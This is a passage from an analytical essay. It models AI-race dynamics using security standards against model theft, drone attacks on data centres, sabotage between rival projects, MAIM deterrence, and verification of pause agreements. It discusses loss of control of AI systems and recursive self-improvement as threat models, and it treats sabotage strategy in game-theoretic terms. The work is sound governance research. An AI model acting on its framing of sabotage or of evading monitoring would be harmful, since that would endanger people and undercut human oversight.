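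The draft standard assumes an attacker comparable to a thousand specialists, with years to work and up to a billion dollars to spend. It calls for a network with no outside connection. Within that network, the most capable models sit in sealed enclaves, each in a single building, where computers run only code tested and signed in advance. A physical limit on outgoing data slows the theft of a model even if every other defence fails. People entering the most sensitive areas need deep vetting and work in pairs.

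Most of these measures slow research more than they add to spending. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the limit on data may make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites. They suggest, speculatively, that staff could carry each day's updates between sites on encrypted drives. Thiergart had said in 2025 that the extreme compartmentalisation of American government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs", that government clearances take too long for the industry, and that engineers would refuse to move to the desert to live beside the data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists the balance between security and productivity among its "wicked" problems, which have no purely technical fix.

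These security rules would also slow safety research. Interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings, needs access to the model, so under the draft standard it would have to happen inside the sealed enclaves, under the same rules about signed code. A test that a researcher could once have written and run in an afternoon would have to wait for approval. In the even race, hardening only competes with safety for money. Here it would also make each hour of safety work less productive, though nobody knows by how much.

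A laboratory can't buy this protection at the last moment either, because secure buildings and chips with the right features take years to plan. The International AI Safety Report also predicts that securing supply chains and facilities would take years. The task force wants laboratories to have the option of level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. A project could then pay for the long, expensive preparation early and accept the measures that slow daily research only when an attack looked likely.

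### Dispersal and data centres

Data centres are now being physically attacked. Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 and damaged another in Bahrain. In September, Amazon concluded that it could not restore data that customers had stored only at two of these sites. Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres of the Russian company Yandex in October, along with supercomputers whose American chips Russia can't easily replace. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026) describes both campaigns and notes that insurance in the Gulf has become more expensive.

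The Emirates had been planning a 5-gigawatt AI site, one of the largest outside the United States. Reuters reported in September that the government was quietly revising the plan because of the war (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that a network of smaller, hardened sites would replace the single ten-square-mile campus. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) lists the project among those the country may put below ground.

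Splitting a large site into smaller ones gives up the savings from building at scale. Stein (2026) argues in *How drone warfare is rewriting the economics of infrastructure* that cheap drones have turned concentration from a cost advantage into a security risk. If protecting a site delays it, the delay may cost more than the construction work. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found, using a financial model of data centres, that how soon a site gets power matters more than energy prices or tax breaks. A one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life. At the same rate, delaying 5 gigawatts of capacity by a year would cost more than $25 billion, although American figures may not carry over to the Gulf.

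Dispersal also conflicts with the defences against theft. A single sealed building is the easiest to guard against spies. Spreading the work over many small sites makes it harder to bomb, but the sites need fast links between them, which the draft standard restricts. Under the standard, laboratories would choose their building rules according to whether they mainly fear theft or also fear sabotage. A laboratory that fears both may have to pay for both kinds of protection, or train its models more slowly.

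### Who protects themselves first

Protection slows a project down, so each developer would prefer that its rival adopt it first. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), recommends security level 4 for models that could automate AI research, but insists that the frontier AI field adopt it "as a whole". For models that are good at manipulating people, the same framework cites harm to innovation as a reason against stronger security.

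The dilemma also arises in the even race. Suppose protection is a fixed package that takes a quarter of a project's effort and raises the winner's chance of surviving an attack from 60 to 85 per cent. Each project sees whether the other has adopted the package, then divides the rest of its effort between speed and safety. The table shows a project's payoff.

| | Rival unprotected | Rival protected |
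|---|---|---|
| Project unprotected | 0.200 | 0.224 |
| Project protected | 0.189 | 0.213 |

Whatever the rival does, a project is better off without protection. Yet each project's payoff is 0.213 if both buy the protection package and 0.200 if neither does, so both would welcome a rule that made everyone buy it. A project that buys it alone loses a third of its payoff to the slower pace, and its chance of survival would have to rise by half to make up for that. If both buy it, a rise of one-third is enough.

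Everyone else might feel differently about such a rule. If neither project has protection, safety is 0.67 and total risk is 20 per cent. If both have it, safety is 0.50 and total risk is 43 per cent, because more launches happen and each is more dangerous. Even if the package did as much for safety as ordinary safety work, total risk would be 28 per cent. These figures exclude theft and the harm a successful attack does to people nearby, so they do not justify leaving laboratories unguarded. But industry-wide support for a security standard does not guarantee that the standard improves safety.

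### Security as a loss of resources

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that whether poorer racers are more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Below it, firms expect to gain from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. Above it, they expect AGI to do them more harm than good but race anyway. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives rises on one side of the critical size and falls on the other.

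Support for firms helps when there are few competitors. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that firms in such a market have room to pursue both safety and new capability when they receive more support. The effect reverses in a crowded market, which implies that the same support makes AGI more dangerous there.

If the cost of hardening against sabotage is treated as lost resources, it would delay AGI however many firms compete. It would also make the eventual launch more dangerous in a market with few firms, which is the relevant case if the frontier consists of three or four laboratories that all expect to profit from winning. In a crowded market, it would make the launch less dangerous. High security costs might therefore help if the frontier includes many firms that privately consider the race a bad bet.

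The even race can produce only the first of these results, not the reversal. With a budget of B instead of 1, its equilibrium safety is 2B/3, so a poorer project is always less safe, however many projects compete. This is because no firm in the even race expects launching to leave it worse off. At full enmity, losing is already as bad as a catastrophe, so winning is better than losing even if the launch has only a small chance of being safe.

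A strict security standard might also drive out small laboratories, because sealed buildings and vetting departments cost them about as much as they cost large ones. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms are under less pressure to hurry when there are fewer of them. In the even race, safety likewise rises from 0.60 with three projects to 0.67 with two. Safety therefore rises overall if hardening eliminates one of three projects and takes less than a tenth of each survivor's effort.

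Gan's model of three laboratories suggests that security rules could also leave less computing power for paying customers. Suppose the rules make each laboratory's research computers a fifth less productive. If half of all computing power still went to research, Gan's formula would give an arrival date of 19.3 months instead of 18, a welcome delay. But the laboratories would want as much in return for accepting another month of delay as they did before the rules. They would therefore move computers from customers to research, raising the research share to 62.5 per cent, and still finish after 18 months.

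All the computers are taken from customers here because Gan fixes the share for safety research and leaves customer revenue out of the laboratories' payoffs. A real company would be more reluctant to cut off its customers and more tempted to take the computers from safety research. If security also slows safety research, the 18 months become more dangerous even though their length doesn't change.

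### Hiding

Secrecy is another form of hardening, since saboteurs can't easily disrupt a training run they don't know about. It is often fairly cheap, so it takes little from a project's safety budget, but it makes it harder for a rival to see that the project is holding back.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study this with two firms that could both keep to the pace of safety research. Each firm's new model stays hidden for a time L before it becomes public, earns money and adds to the danger. A firm that secretly speeds up can therefore pull ahead for a time L before its rival finds out. If safety research advances at speed g (here not the exponent on hardening) and the top speed is 1, the firm gains a lead of L × (1 − g). The rival can then start racing too, but it never closes the gap.

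Whether firms give in to this temptation depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is low, they race whatever the lag. If it is high enough, each firm keeps to the safe pace even if its rival races. Secrecy makes no difference in either case. At intermediate levels of danger, firms keep to the safe pace only if the lag is below a certain length.

That limit is easy to calculate if the disaster rate is the same whenever capability is ahead of safety. In the earlier example, the profit rates α and β are 2 and 1, and safety advances at half of top speed. With a discount rate of 3, which Fudenberg and Koh use in their own examples, the intermediate band runs from a disaster rate of 0.5 to 1.

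| Disaster rate | Longest lag at which restraint holds | Lead a cheat gains by then | Extra profit from that lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 19% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 36% |

One unit of time here is how long a firm at top speed takes to multiply its profits by about seven if its rival stands still. At a disaster rate of 0.8, two firms that each hide their work for 0.3 units can trust each other to go slowly. If fear of sabotage leads them to hide it for 0.4 units, they race, even if neither has been attacked or had cut its safety spending beforehand.

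The model assumes that a hidden AI system is harmless and unprofitable until its release. That assumption is a poor fit for the case that worries security planners. The task force designed its level 5 mainly for a laboratory close to automating its own research. It argues that an AI system there becomes worth more for speeding up internal work than for serving customers. Secret racing is more profitable than the table shows if a hidden system also helps to build the next one, but less attractive if the system can cause a disaster before release, because that adds to the danger for the firm itself.

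Gan's model supports the same worry by considering what would happen without secrecy. If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research because its discoveries would advance everyone. The laboratories would then slow to the pace that a common rule would set. Gan grants that real publication is late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals read it too. Still, secrecy involves a trade-off. It preserves the leader's lead, which makes the winner more careful in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but it also preserves the reward for getting ahead, which drives the race in Gan's.

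A partial solution is to reveal a project's progress without revealing where its computers are or how its methods work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having an outside evaluator, such as the AI testing organisation METR, work inside the firm so that rivals learn of its progress before release. Saboteurs would also learn from this, mainly about when to strike, but a capability score would help them much less than a floor plan. Disclosure therefore looks worthwhile wherever the firms are in the intermediate band, although it requires the firm to admit outsiders to the areas that a level 5 standard restricts most tightly.

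### Paying for attacks

Economists have studied sabotage between competitors since at least 1989, when Edward Lazear published *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*. Workers competing for a promotion can do their own jobs better or make a colleague do worse. A wider gap between the winner's pay and the loser's encourages both, so an employer may gain by narrowing it. Kai Konrad's *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (2000) adds that sabotaging one rival also helps all the other contestants, so sabotage loses its appeal when there are many of them.

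Both effects carry over to the even race, though what gets crowded out is now safety. Leave hardening aside and let each project spend a share a of its effort on sabotage, which divides its rival's speed by 1 + m × a. At an m of 6, the first hundredth of a project's effort slows the rival by nearly 6 per cent. Halving a rival's speed does as much for a project's odds as doubling its own, so its chance of winning depends on x × (1 + m × a) compared with the same product for its rival. Setting the percentage gains equal, as before, gives

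s = (1 + 1/m) / 2, with x = s/2 and a = s/2 − 1/m.

When m is 6, safety falls from 0.67 to 0.58, speed is 0.29, and each project spends an eighth of its effort on sabotage. The attacks slow each project by 43 per cent, so they cancel out and each still wins half the time. But the risk per launch rises from 33 to 42 per cent, and payoffs fall from 0.333 to 0.292.

If m is 3 or less, the formula gives no positive amount of sabotage, because projects gain more by putting that effort into speed. Safety never falls below one half, however effective sabotage becomes. Doubling the effectiveness of sabotage does not double spending on it, because each project needs less effort to do the same damage.

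The risk is lower when only one project can attack than when both can. When m is 6, the attacker's safety is 0.62, the victim's is 0.64, and the risk is 37 per cent. The attacker's payoff rises only from 0.333 to 0.345, because sabotage uses up effort that the attacker could have spent on safety. Even this small gain makes attacking worthwhile, so two projects that can both attack end up worse off than if neither could.

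Lazear's remedy of narrowing the gap between winning and losing, in this case by halving enmity, works quite well. At an enmity of one half, safety is 0.80 without sabotage and 0.78 with sabotage at an m of 6. Each project then spends less than 3 per cent of its effort on attacks, compared with 12.5 per cent at full enmity. An agreement to share the prize, like the pledges of profits that Bova and colleagues analyse, would therefore discourage sabotage as well as haste.

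Konrad's point that sabotage falls as the number of competitors rises also holds here. If a project can slow only one rival at a time, sabotage among N equal projects becomes worthwhile when m exceeds 2N − 1, which is 3 for two projects, 5 for three and 9 for five. However, races with more projects are less safe even without sabotage.

Projects that have to defend themselves have less effort left for attacks. When the outside saboteurs from the hardening calculation are included, with a g of 0.5, each project puts 23 per cent of its effort into hardening and 7 per cent into sabotage, and safety is 0.47. Together, hardening and sabotage reduce safety by somewhat less than the sum of their separate effects.

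All these losses come from the projects' own budgets, but a company would be more likely to leave attacks on a foreign rival to its country's intelligence services. If each country's services slow the other side's project by the same percentage, x/(x + y) doesn't change, so safety stays at 0.67. Two projects that each lose 43 per cent of their speed to these attacks are therefore safer than two that do the same damage to each other with their own money. Equal percentages don't cancel in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where they shrink the lead.

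Time has no value in the even race, so it also leaves out how an equal slowdown might help safety research. In the same example as before, Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep to a safe pace when the disaster rate is at least 0.5. If outside attacks cut both firms' top speed by a quarter without slowing safety research, a rate of 0.25 would be enough, because racing would gain them so little over the safe pace. Attacks on data centres would probably slow safety research too, since it runs on the same chips. But even if it also slowed by a quarter, the required rate would be 0.375, so restraint would still be easier than before the attacks.

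## Threats that reward restraint

Attacks that slow two countries equally may make it easier for both to hold back, but they hit careful and careless projects alike. An attacker that spares careful projects gives both countries a direct reason to invest in safety. The strength of that incentive depends on how well the attacker can tell a careful project from a careless one.

In the even race, let a saboteur strike the winner just before its launch, and let nobody launch if the strike succeeds. The saboteur goes partly by the safety it observes and partly by the safety it expects from such projects in general. The winner survives with probability

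r × s + (1 − r) × E.

Here s is the winner's own safety, E is the level the saboteur expects, and r measures how well the saboteur sees actual safety, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). A project can change s but not E. Its payoff is

[r × s + (1 − r) × E] × s × x / (x + y).

More safety now pays twice, because it makes a good launch more likely and an attack less likely. In equilibrium the saboteur's expectation is correct, so E equals s and the chance of survival is simply s. A little extra safety then raises the payoff in proportion to 1/s through the launch and r/s through survival. A little extra speed raises it in proportion to 1/(2x), as in the hardening calculation. Setting the two equal gives

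(1 + r)/s = 1/(2(1 − s)), and therefore s = 2(1 + r) / (3 + 2r).

| How well the saboteur sees (r) | Safety | Chance that the winner is attacked | Total risk | Payoff of each project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0.67 | 0% | 33% | 0.333 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 33% | 22% | 0.222 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 25% | 19% | 0.281 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 20% | 16% | 0.320 |

A saboteur that can't observe how careful the projects are makes launches no safer. Total risk falls only because a third of the winners never launch. The more accurately the saboteur can observe their care, the safer launches become and the rarer attacks are, so the projects themselves also do better.

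Even when a saboteur can see a project clearly, the threat of sabotage encourages restraint only if the project believes that recklessness brings an attack and that restraint prevents one. If the saboteur sees perfectly, the threat's effect depends on the ratio of the project's chance of survival when it is completely safe to its chance when it takes no precautions.

| Survival with no precautions | Survival with complete safety | Equilibrium safety |
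|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.69 |
| 50% | 100% | 0.74 |
| 0% | 100% | 0.80 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.55 |

The threat in the first row is frightening but does nothing for safety, because careful projects are in as much danger as careless ones. In the last row, careful projects are easier targets, perhaps because they admit inspectors and test for longer, so the threat makes everyone less careful. A threat can reward restraint without guaranteeing that careful projects survive. If the saboteur destroyed half of the completely safe projects but all of the reckless ones, safety would still be 0.80.

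### A line that projects can see

A saboteur could instead announce a minimum level of safety and strike only projects below it. When both projects in the even race held their safety at 0.9, either could raise its payoff from 0.45 to 0.54 if it alone sped up. If the minimum is 0.9, a 16 per cent chance of being caught and destroyed is enough to remove the incentive to speed up. A clear minimum can therefore produce more safety with fewer attacks than the gradual threat in the first table.

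The threat of attack may also fail to restrain either project. If both already ignore the line, neither gains by complying alone unless the chance of attack is above about 38 per cent. Between 16 and 38 per cent, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and the threat does not determine which one the projects reach.

Mistaken strikes on compliant projects also make the threat less effective. A saboteur that catches 30 per cent of violators can keep projects at 0.9 only if it wrongly strikes fewer than about 16 per cent of compliant ones. A saboteur that detects most violations but often strikes compliant projects may therefore do less for safety than one that misses most violations but rarely strikes by mistake.

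Keeping the line secret has an intermediate effect. If projects think the line is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a project's chance of being above it equals its safety. In this case, shown in the last row of the first table, safety is 0.80 and one winner in five is destroyed, whereas none would be destroyed with a known line that worked perfectly.

### Whether the attacker would hold back

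These calculations take the saboteur's behaviour as given. A rival state would have reasons of its own. If it lets the other side launch, it gets (1 − e) × s, where e is enmity and s is the other side's safety. Call its payoff from attacking v, after allowing for the danger of war. It then prefers to attack when

s < v / (1 − e).

With v at 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the rival attacks projects whose safety is below 0.6 and spares the rest. At an enmity of 0.7 it spares only a completely safe project, and above that it attacks however careful the project is. If war is so dangerous that v is negative, the rival never attacks. A self-interested rival would both punish recklessness and reward restraint only when v is between zero and 1 − e. This is harder to achieve between bitter enemies, because each fears the other's success, and safety makes that success more likely.

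### What Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is meant to stop

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect states to sabotage bids for dominance in any case and want to turn that impulse into orderly deterrence. States would discuss which projects they could not tolerate, escalate in steps from covert interference to open strikes, and allow inspections. They would also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals could no longer threaten them.

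They mainly want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, answering critics in AI Frontiers, give two reasons why it would alarm other states. The state running it might use the result to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it, which even its allies would fear.

These fears lead to different threats. Better safety work reduces the danger of losing control, so a state that would attack to prevent that could spare a careful project. But safety work doesn't reassure a state that fears domination. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves remark that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. To a state with that fear, a project with excellent precautions and a six-month lead could be a more urgent target than a sloppy one with no prospect of success.

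*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates two versions of the proposal that readers often confuse. The descriptive version, as IAPS puts it, is that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone, because of threatened or actual sabotage. The normative version is that well-meaning people should try to get the United States and China to advance slowly and safely together while each can still sabotage the other. The descriptive version could be right without anyone becoming more careful, so the normative version needs some further reason for the two countries to use the extra time well.

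The hardening example shows how a threat that punishes speed differs from one that rewards safety. With a g of 0.5, each project put half of its effort into safety and a quarter each into speed and hardening. Suppose a rival state now makes its own threat. If a project's chance of escaping the rival's attack is 1 − x, where x is its speed, speed falls from 0.25 to 0.17, but safety rises only to 0.56 because some of the freed effort goes into hardening. If the chance of escape instead equals the project's safety, speed also falls to 0.17, but safety rises to 0.67. The second threat slows the projects by the same third as the first but adds three times as much safety.

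Hendrycks and Khoja make one argument that bears directly on safety. They say that if states threaten to attack projects that use especially risky methods, such as recursion, a rival that refuses to stop may at least choose a less risky method. The even race supports this up to a point. Suppose recursion doubles the speed a project gets from each unit of effort and makes a safe launch a tenth less likely. Without threats, both projects adopt it, and effective safety falls from 0.67 to 0.60. If both are still using ordinary methods, an 18 per cent chance of attack on any project that switches is enough to stop them switching, so safety stays at 0.67. It goes no higher because the threat does not reward projects for taking more care with the permitted methods.

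### Seeing safety from outside

A state that wants to reward careful projects has to identify them. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could even follow a rival's progress. Intelligence services can count chips and data centres, but new algorithms also matter and are much harder to detect. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors.

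Arnold describes two ways a state could misjudge a rival's progress. It might attack a rival that is stockpiling chips for a national cloud service because it mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence, or it might miss a new design and react too late. Fear of reacting too late could push each side to strike first on weak evidence. A rival might also spread false information to make its progress look slower than it is.

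Safety is even harder to observe, because a data centre looks much the same from orbit whether the people inside test their models for a week or a year. A state that judged its rival by chips, buildings and electricity would have an r close to zero, and safety in the even race would stay at 0.67. Secrecy would lower r further.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal, and they recommend inspections and ways of verifying where chips are. This fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger of mistaken attacks. But the measures they list mostly concern the location and use of computers. To raise r, inspectors would also have to examine safety tests, including results a laboratory would prefer to keep private.

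Getting inspectors in is a further obstacle. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, finds the argument circular. States are supposed to win inspections by threatening to attack projects that cross a line, but without inspections they can't tell who has crossed it. They would have to threaten other targets, such as AI projects that are not dangerous or assets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and Khoja instead expect deterrence to begin with ordinary espionage and cyberattacks, and think states will accept verification only once they have a strong reason to prefer it to an open race. If they are right, threats would still depend little on how safe a project is in the early years, when projects are forming habits they will later have to change.

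### Where to draw the line

Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, the launch of a weapon. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that AI has no such moment. A state can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Abecassis adds that AI capabilities tend to advance together. A model built for programming will probably also be good at AI research, and developers can extend its abilities after training. He thinks a red line at fully automated research would come very late, because recursive self-improvement might be over before anyone could respond.

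Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most forecasts, a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have not specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. Governments could clarify their positions in regular talks.

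The result for the secret line in the even race partly supports them, since vagueness about how much safety is enough still encouraged caution. Vagueness about what kind of behaviour matters is more harmful. A project that can't tell whether a rival will react to its tests, its chips or its lead has no reason to think that better tests will protect it. The ratio that determines the results in the second table then moves towards 1, and safety falls back towards 0.67.

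A line close to the end of development also leaves a long stretch before it in which the threat has no effect. Two projects could race through that stretch, cutting precautions, and stop just short of the line with systems that neither understood well. MIRI's essay suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can see more easily. Such a line would apply no matter how careful a project is, so it would help safety mainly by gaining time.

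### Whether anyone would strike

Wildeford and Delaney argue that fear of retaliation could deter sabotage. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so a Chinese attack on an American AI project could start a nuclear war, and China's leaders might prefer to risk American dominance. Cyberattacks might also fail, and owners can rebuild data centres or move the work elsewhere. In the notation above, v might be negative, and if a project's leaders know this, the threat of sabotage gives them no reason to avoid recklessness.

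Abecassis thinks sabotage would delay a rival without stopping it. Developers who notice corrupted training can return to an earlier copy of the model. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept advancing, more slowly. He had not come across an exercise in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development. Sabotage this routine is no longer a conditional threat. A project that expects a steady level of interference whatever it does is back in the neutral case, or in one of the cases where attacks shift the lead.

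Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr object that restraint doesn't prevent loss, because a state that halts its programme loses the same thing as a state whose programme is destroyed, so it might as well carry on. This objection applies fully if the attacker demands a complete halt. But if the attacker demands only more care, a project that complies keeps a good chance at the prize, and two projects that both comply can do better than they would in an unrestricted race.

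Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their proposal can be useful even against a state that won't be deterred. Mild attacks would show that others are serious, and the state would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. They count this as a benefit because it slows the bid for dominance. But in the even race, most of the money for hardening came out of safety rather than speed.

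The objections and replies mostly concern whether threats would prevent dominance without causing a war. On the narrower question of safety, the proposal's weakest point seems to be whether attackers can tell which projects are careful. If they can't, even a fully credible threat can't favour those projects.

### Mutual sabotage and shared risk

States might sabotage each other even when both would prefer not to. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, models the United States and China as players in a series of games. The first is a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would gain from cooperating, which produces the most economic growth, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

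Root then adds repeated rounds, the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that might follow from an AI breakthrough. Each addition makes the situation less stable. This is unusual for repetition, which normally makes cooperation easier because players who expect to meet again can punish each other's bad behaviour. The outlook improves only when Root includes accumulating shared dangers such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of the technology. These could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate on non-proliferation.

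An invented example shows how a shared danger can make restraint the better choice. Two states each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage. A state that sabotages alone gets 4, and its victim gets 0. Sabotage is then the better choice whatever the other state does. But suppose each state's sabotage also creates a danger that lowers both payoffs by L. Against a cooperative rival, sabotage now yields 4 − L and cooperation yields 3. Against a hostile one, sabotage yields 1 − 2L and cooperation yields −L. If L is greater than 1, cooperation is better in both cases.

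The result depends on each state's defection adding to the danger. If the first state to defect creates all of it, mutual sabotage yields 1 − L, which is better than the victim's −L however large L is. A state that expects sabotage will therefore sabotage too, though states that trust each other can still cooperate.

That second case resembles Tan's model, in which a worse catastrophe does not deter a launch because the rival will launch anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contrasts this with the nuclear standoff, where a state that waits survives if both sides can retaliate. A more destructive war therefore makes a first strike less attractive. In Tan's AI race, the loser cannot retaliate because the winner dominates completely. Shared danger encourages restraint only if a state can reduce that danger by holding back.

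In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the same kind of table for a choice between racing and holding back. They start with payoffs of 3 each if neither side races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the payoff when both race to 1 each because of the dangers of a race. They also lower the payoff from racing alone to 3, partly because rivals could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres before it got far enough ahead to dominate them.

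With these numbers, mutual restraint is an equilibrium, but only just, because a state would do equally well by racing alone. A stronger threat would make restraint strictly better. If a lone racer again got 4 when it avoided sabotage, but only 1 when sabotage succeeded, a chance of success above one in three would remove the temptation to race. The table has no separate payoff for racing carefully, so it can help explain why a state might slow down but not how it would use the extra time.

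### An agreement with a time limit

If two countries agree to slow down, each needs to know that it could respond in time if the other cheated. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long they would have. In its scenario, two countries stop advancing their AI capabilities but continue safety research. The follower is six months behind, and at first it gets 81 per cent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. Those ideas run out as the gap closes, so if the leader stops and the follower secretly carries on, the follower needs 12 months to catch up rather than six.

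Gan's threat is a return to racing, not sabotage. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A cheat that succeeds gets 3.2, and the country that keeps waiting gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts its programme and both end up with 1.0. The agreement is worth keeping if the chance of being caught is at least

(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or 32 per cent.

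Inspectors must reach that figure within the response window, the time before the follower catches up. If they make an average of m findings a month and the window is w months, the chance of catching a cheat is 1 − exp(−m × w), so m × w must be at least 0.383. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m and cooperation raises it by 1.5, so each country will accept at most 0.056 findings a month. The window must therefore be at least 6.9 months.

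The window shrinks even while both countries comply, because they keep installing computers. In the model, total computing power (compute) doubles every six months, so a country that starts cheating later advances faster.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
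| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring strict enough to deter cheating would cost more than cooperation is worth, and both countries would do better by racing. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. With a two-month delay in restarting development, the agreement could last only until month 10.9.

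These dates come from invented national payoffs, as Gan stresses, and are not predictions for a treaty. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium throughout. With monitoring at the minimum, 68 per cent of secret attempts would succeed, but countries still comply, only because the gamble is not worth taking.

More similar rivals have less time. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at the basic monitoring cost. If the two countries were exactly equal, cheating would put one ahead at once, so an agreement could work only if a small lead was not decisive. If a country needed a 12-month lead to gain a lasting advantage, the limit would be month 12.4.

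Sabotage could replace the return to racing as the punishment. Let a caught cheat lose its programme and end up with 0.6, the payoff of a country left behind. The required chance of catching it falls from 32 to 27 per cent and the required window from 6.9 to about 5.6 months, so the agreement would last a little past month 24. (This calculation assumes that the other country would really attack, and it leaves out the danger of war.)

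A threat to resume racing can also be hard to believe, because racing is dangerous for the country that makes the threat. The figures above assume milder risks than the scenario Gan uses for the rest of the model, in which a race has an 80 per cent probability of catastrophe. At that risk, a leader that caught another country cheating would rather keep waiting than race. Its threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and the agreement can then last until month 10.4. Safety research therefore supports deterrence in this scenario, which the debate over sabotage largely overlooks.

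Gan also considers an agreement that requires both countries to do the same amount of safety research, with verification. This makes cooperation safer and hence more valuable without making cheating more attractive, so the agreement can last until month 25.5. The benefit remains as long as checking the safety work raises the cost of monitoring by less than 27 per cent. This is the closest the model comes to rewarding safety directly, and the reward comes from the terms of an agreement rather than fear of attack.

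### When slower is not safer

A threat or agreement that slows a project leaves more time for safety work, but the time may not be used that way. Gan's simulations separate the effect of the delay from the effect of the safety work. In each case below, the follower keeps racing, and the first country to finish is assumed to end the danger from both countries.

| What the leader does | Probability of a global catastrophe |
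|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all its compute to customers | 71% |
| Keeps racing but moves compute from customers to safety research | 57% |
| Pauses for 12 months and uses the freed compute for safety research | 29% |
| Slows down whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% |

A year's pause without safety research achieves less than a larger safety budget with no pause. The last row is the most surprising, because the ceiling makes the leader's own project safer. Without a follower, the ceiling would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent. But it slows the leader mainly near the end of development, when both countries' systems are most dangerous, which gives a less careful follower time to catch up. The follower's contribution to the global probability of catastrophe rises from 13 to 47 percentage points.

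If both countries pause for 12 months and continue their safety research, the probability is 27 per cent. With a 24-month mutual pause, it is 7 per cent if the first country to finish ends the danger, but 79 per cent if the follower completes its project anyway. The benefit of a pause therefore depends heavily on what happens after the first country finishes.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that more time can itself help safety research. If a race doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it, so they learn less from it. Much safety research also consists of tests that show developers when to stop. Drawing on work by Joe Carlsmith, they argue that such tests lose most of their value if competition makes stopping impossible.

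A pause can also lead to faster development later. For example, in the waiting model, if a project has 18 months of development left and the rate of safety learning is again 1 a year, a 12-month pause can have very different results.

| Safety work during the pause | Development time afterwards | Total safety work | Risk per launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 18 months | 18 months | 22% |
| Continues | 18 months | 30 months | 8% |
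| Continues | 6 months | 18 months | 22% |
| Stops | 18 months | 18 months | 22% |
| Stops | 6 months | 6 months | 61% |

If the project catches up completely after a year's pause, safety work continued during the pause only replaces the year lost later. If safety work stops too, the pause makes the launch far more dangerous than no pause would have. A project might catch up like this because it kept buying chips during the pause, or because its staff kept developing ideas they were not allowed to try.

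### Sabotage as enforcement in Plan A

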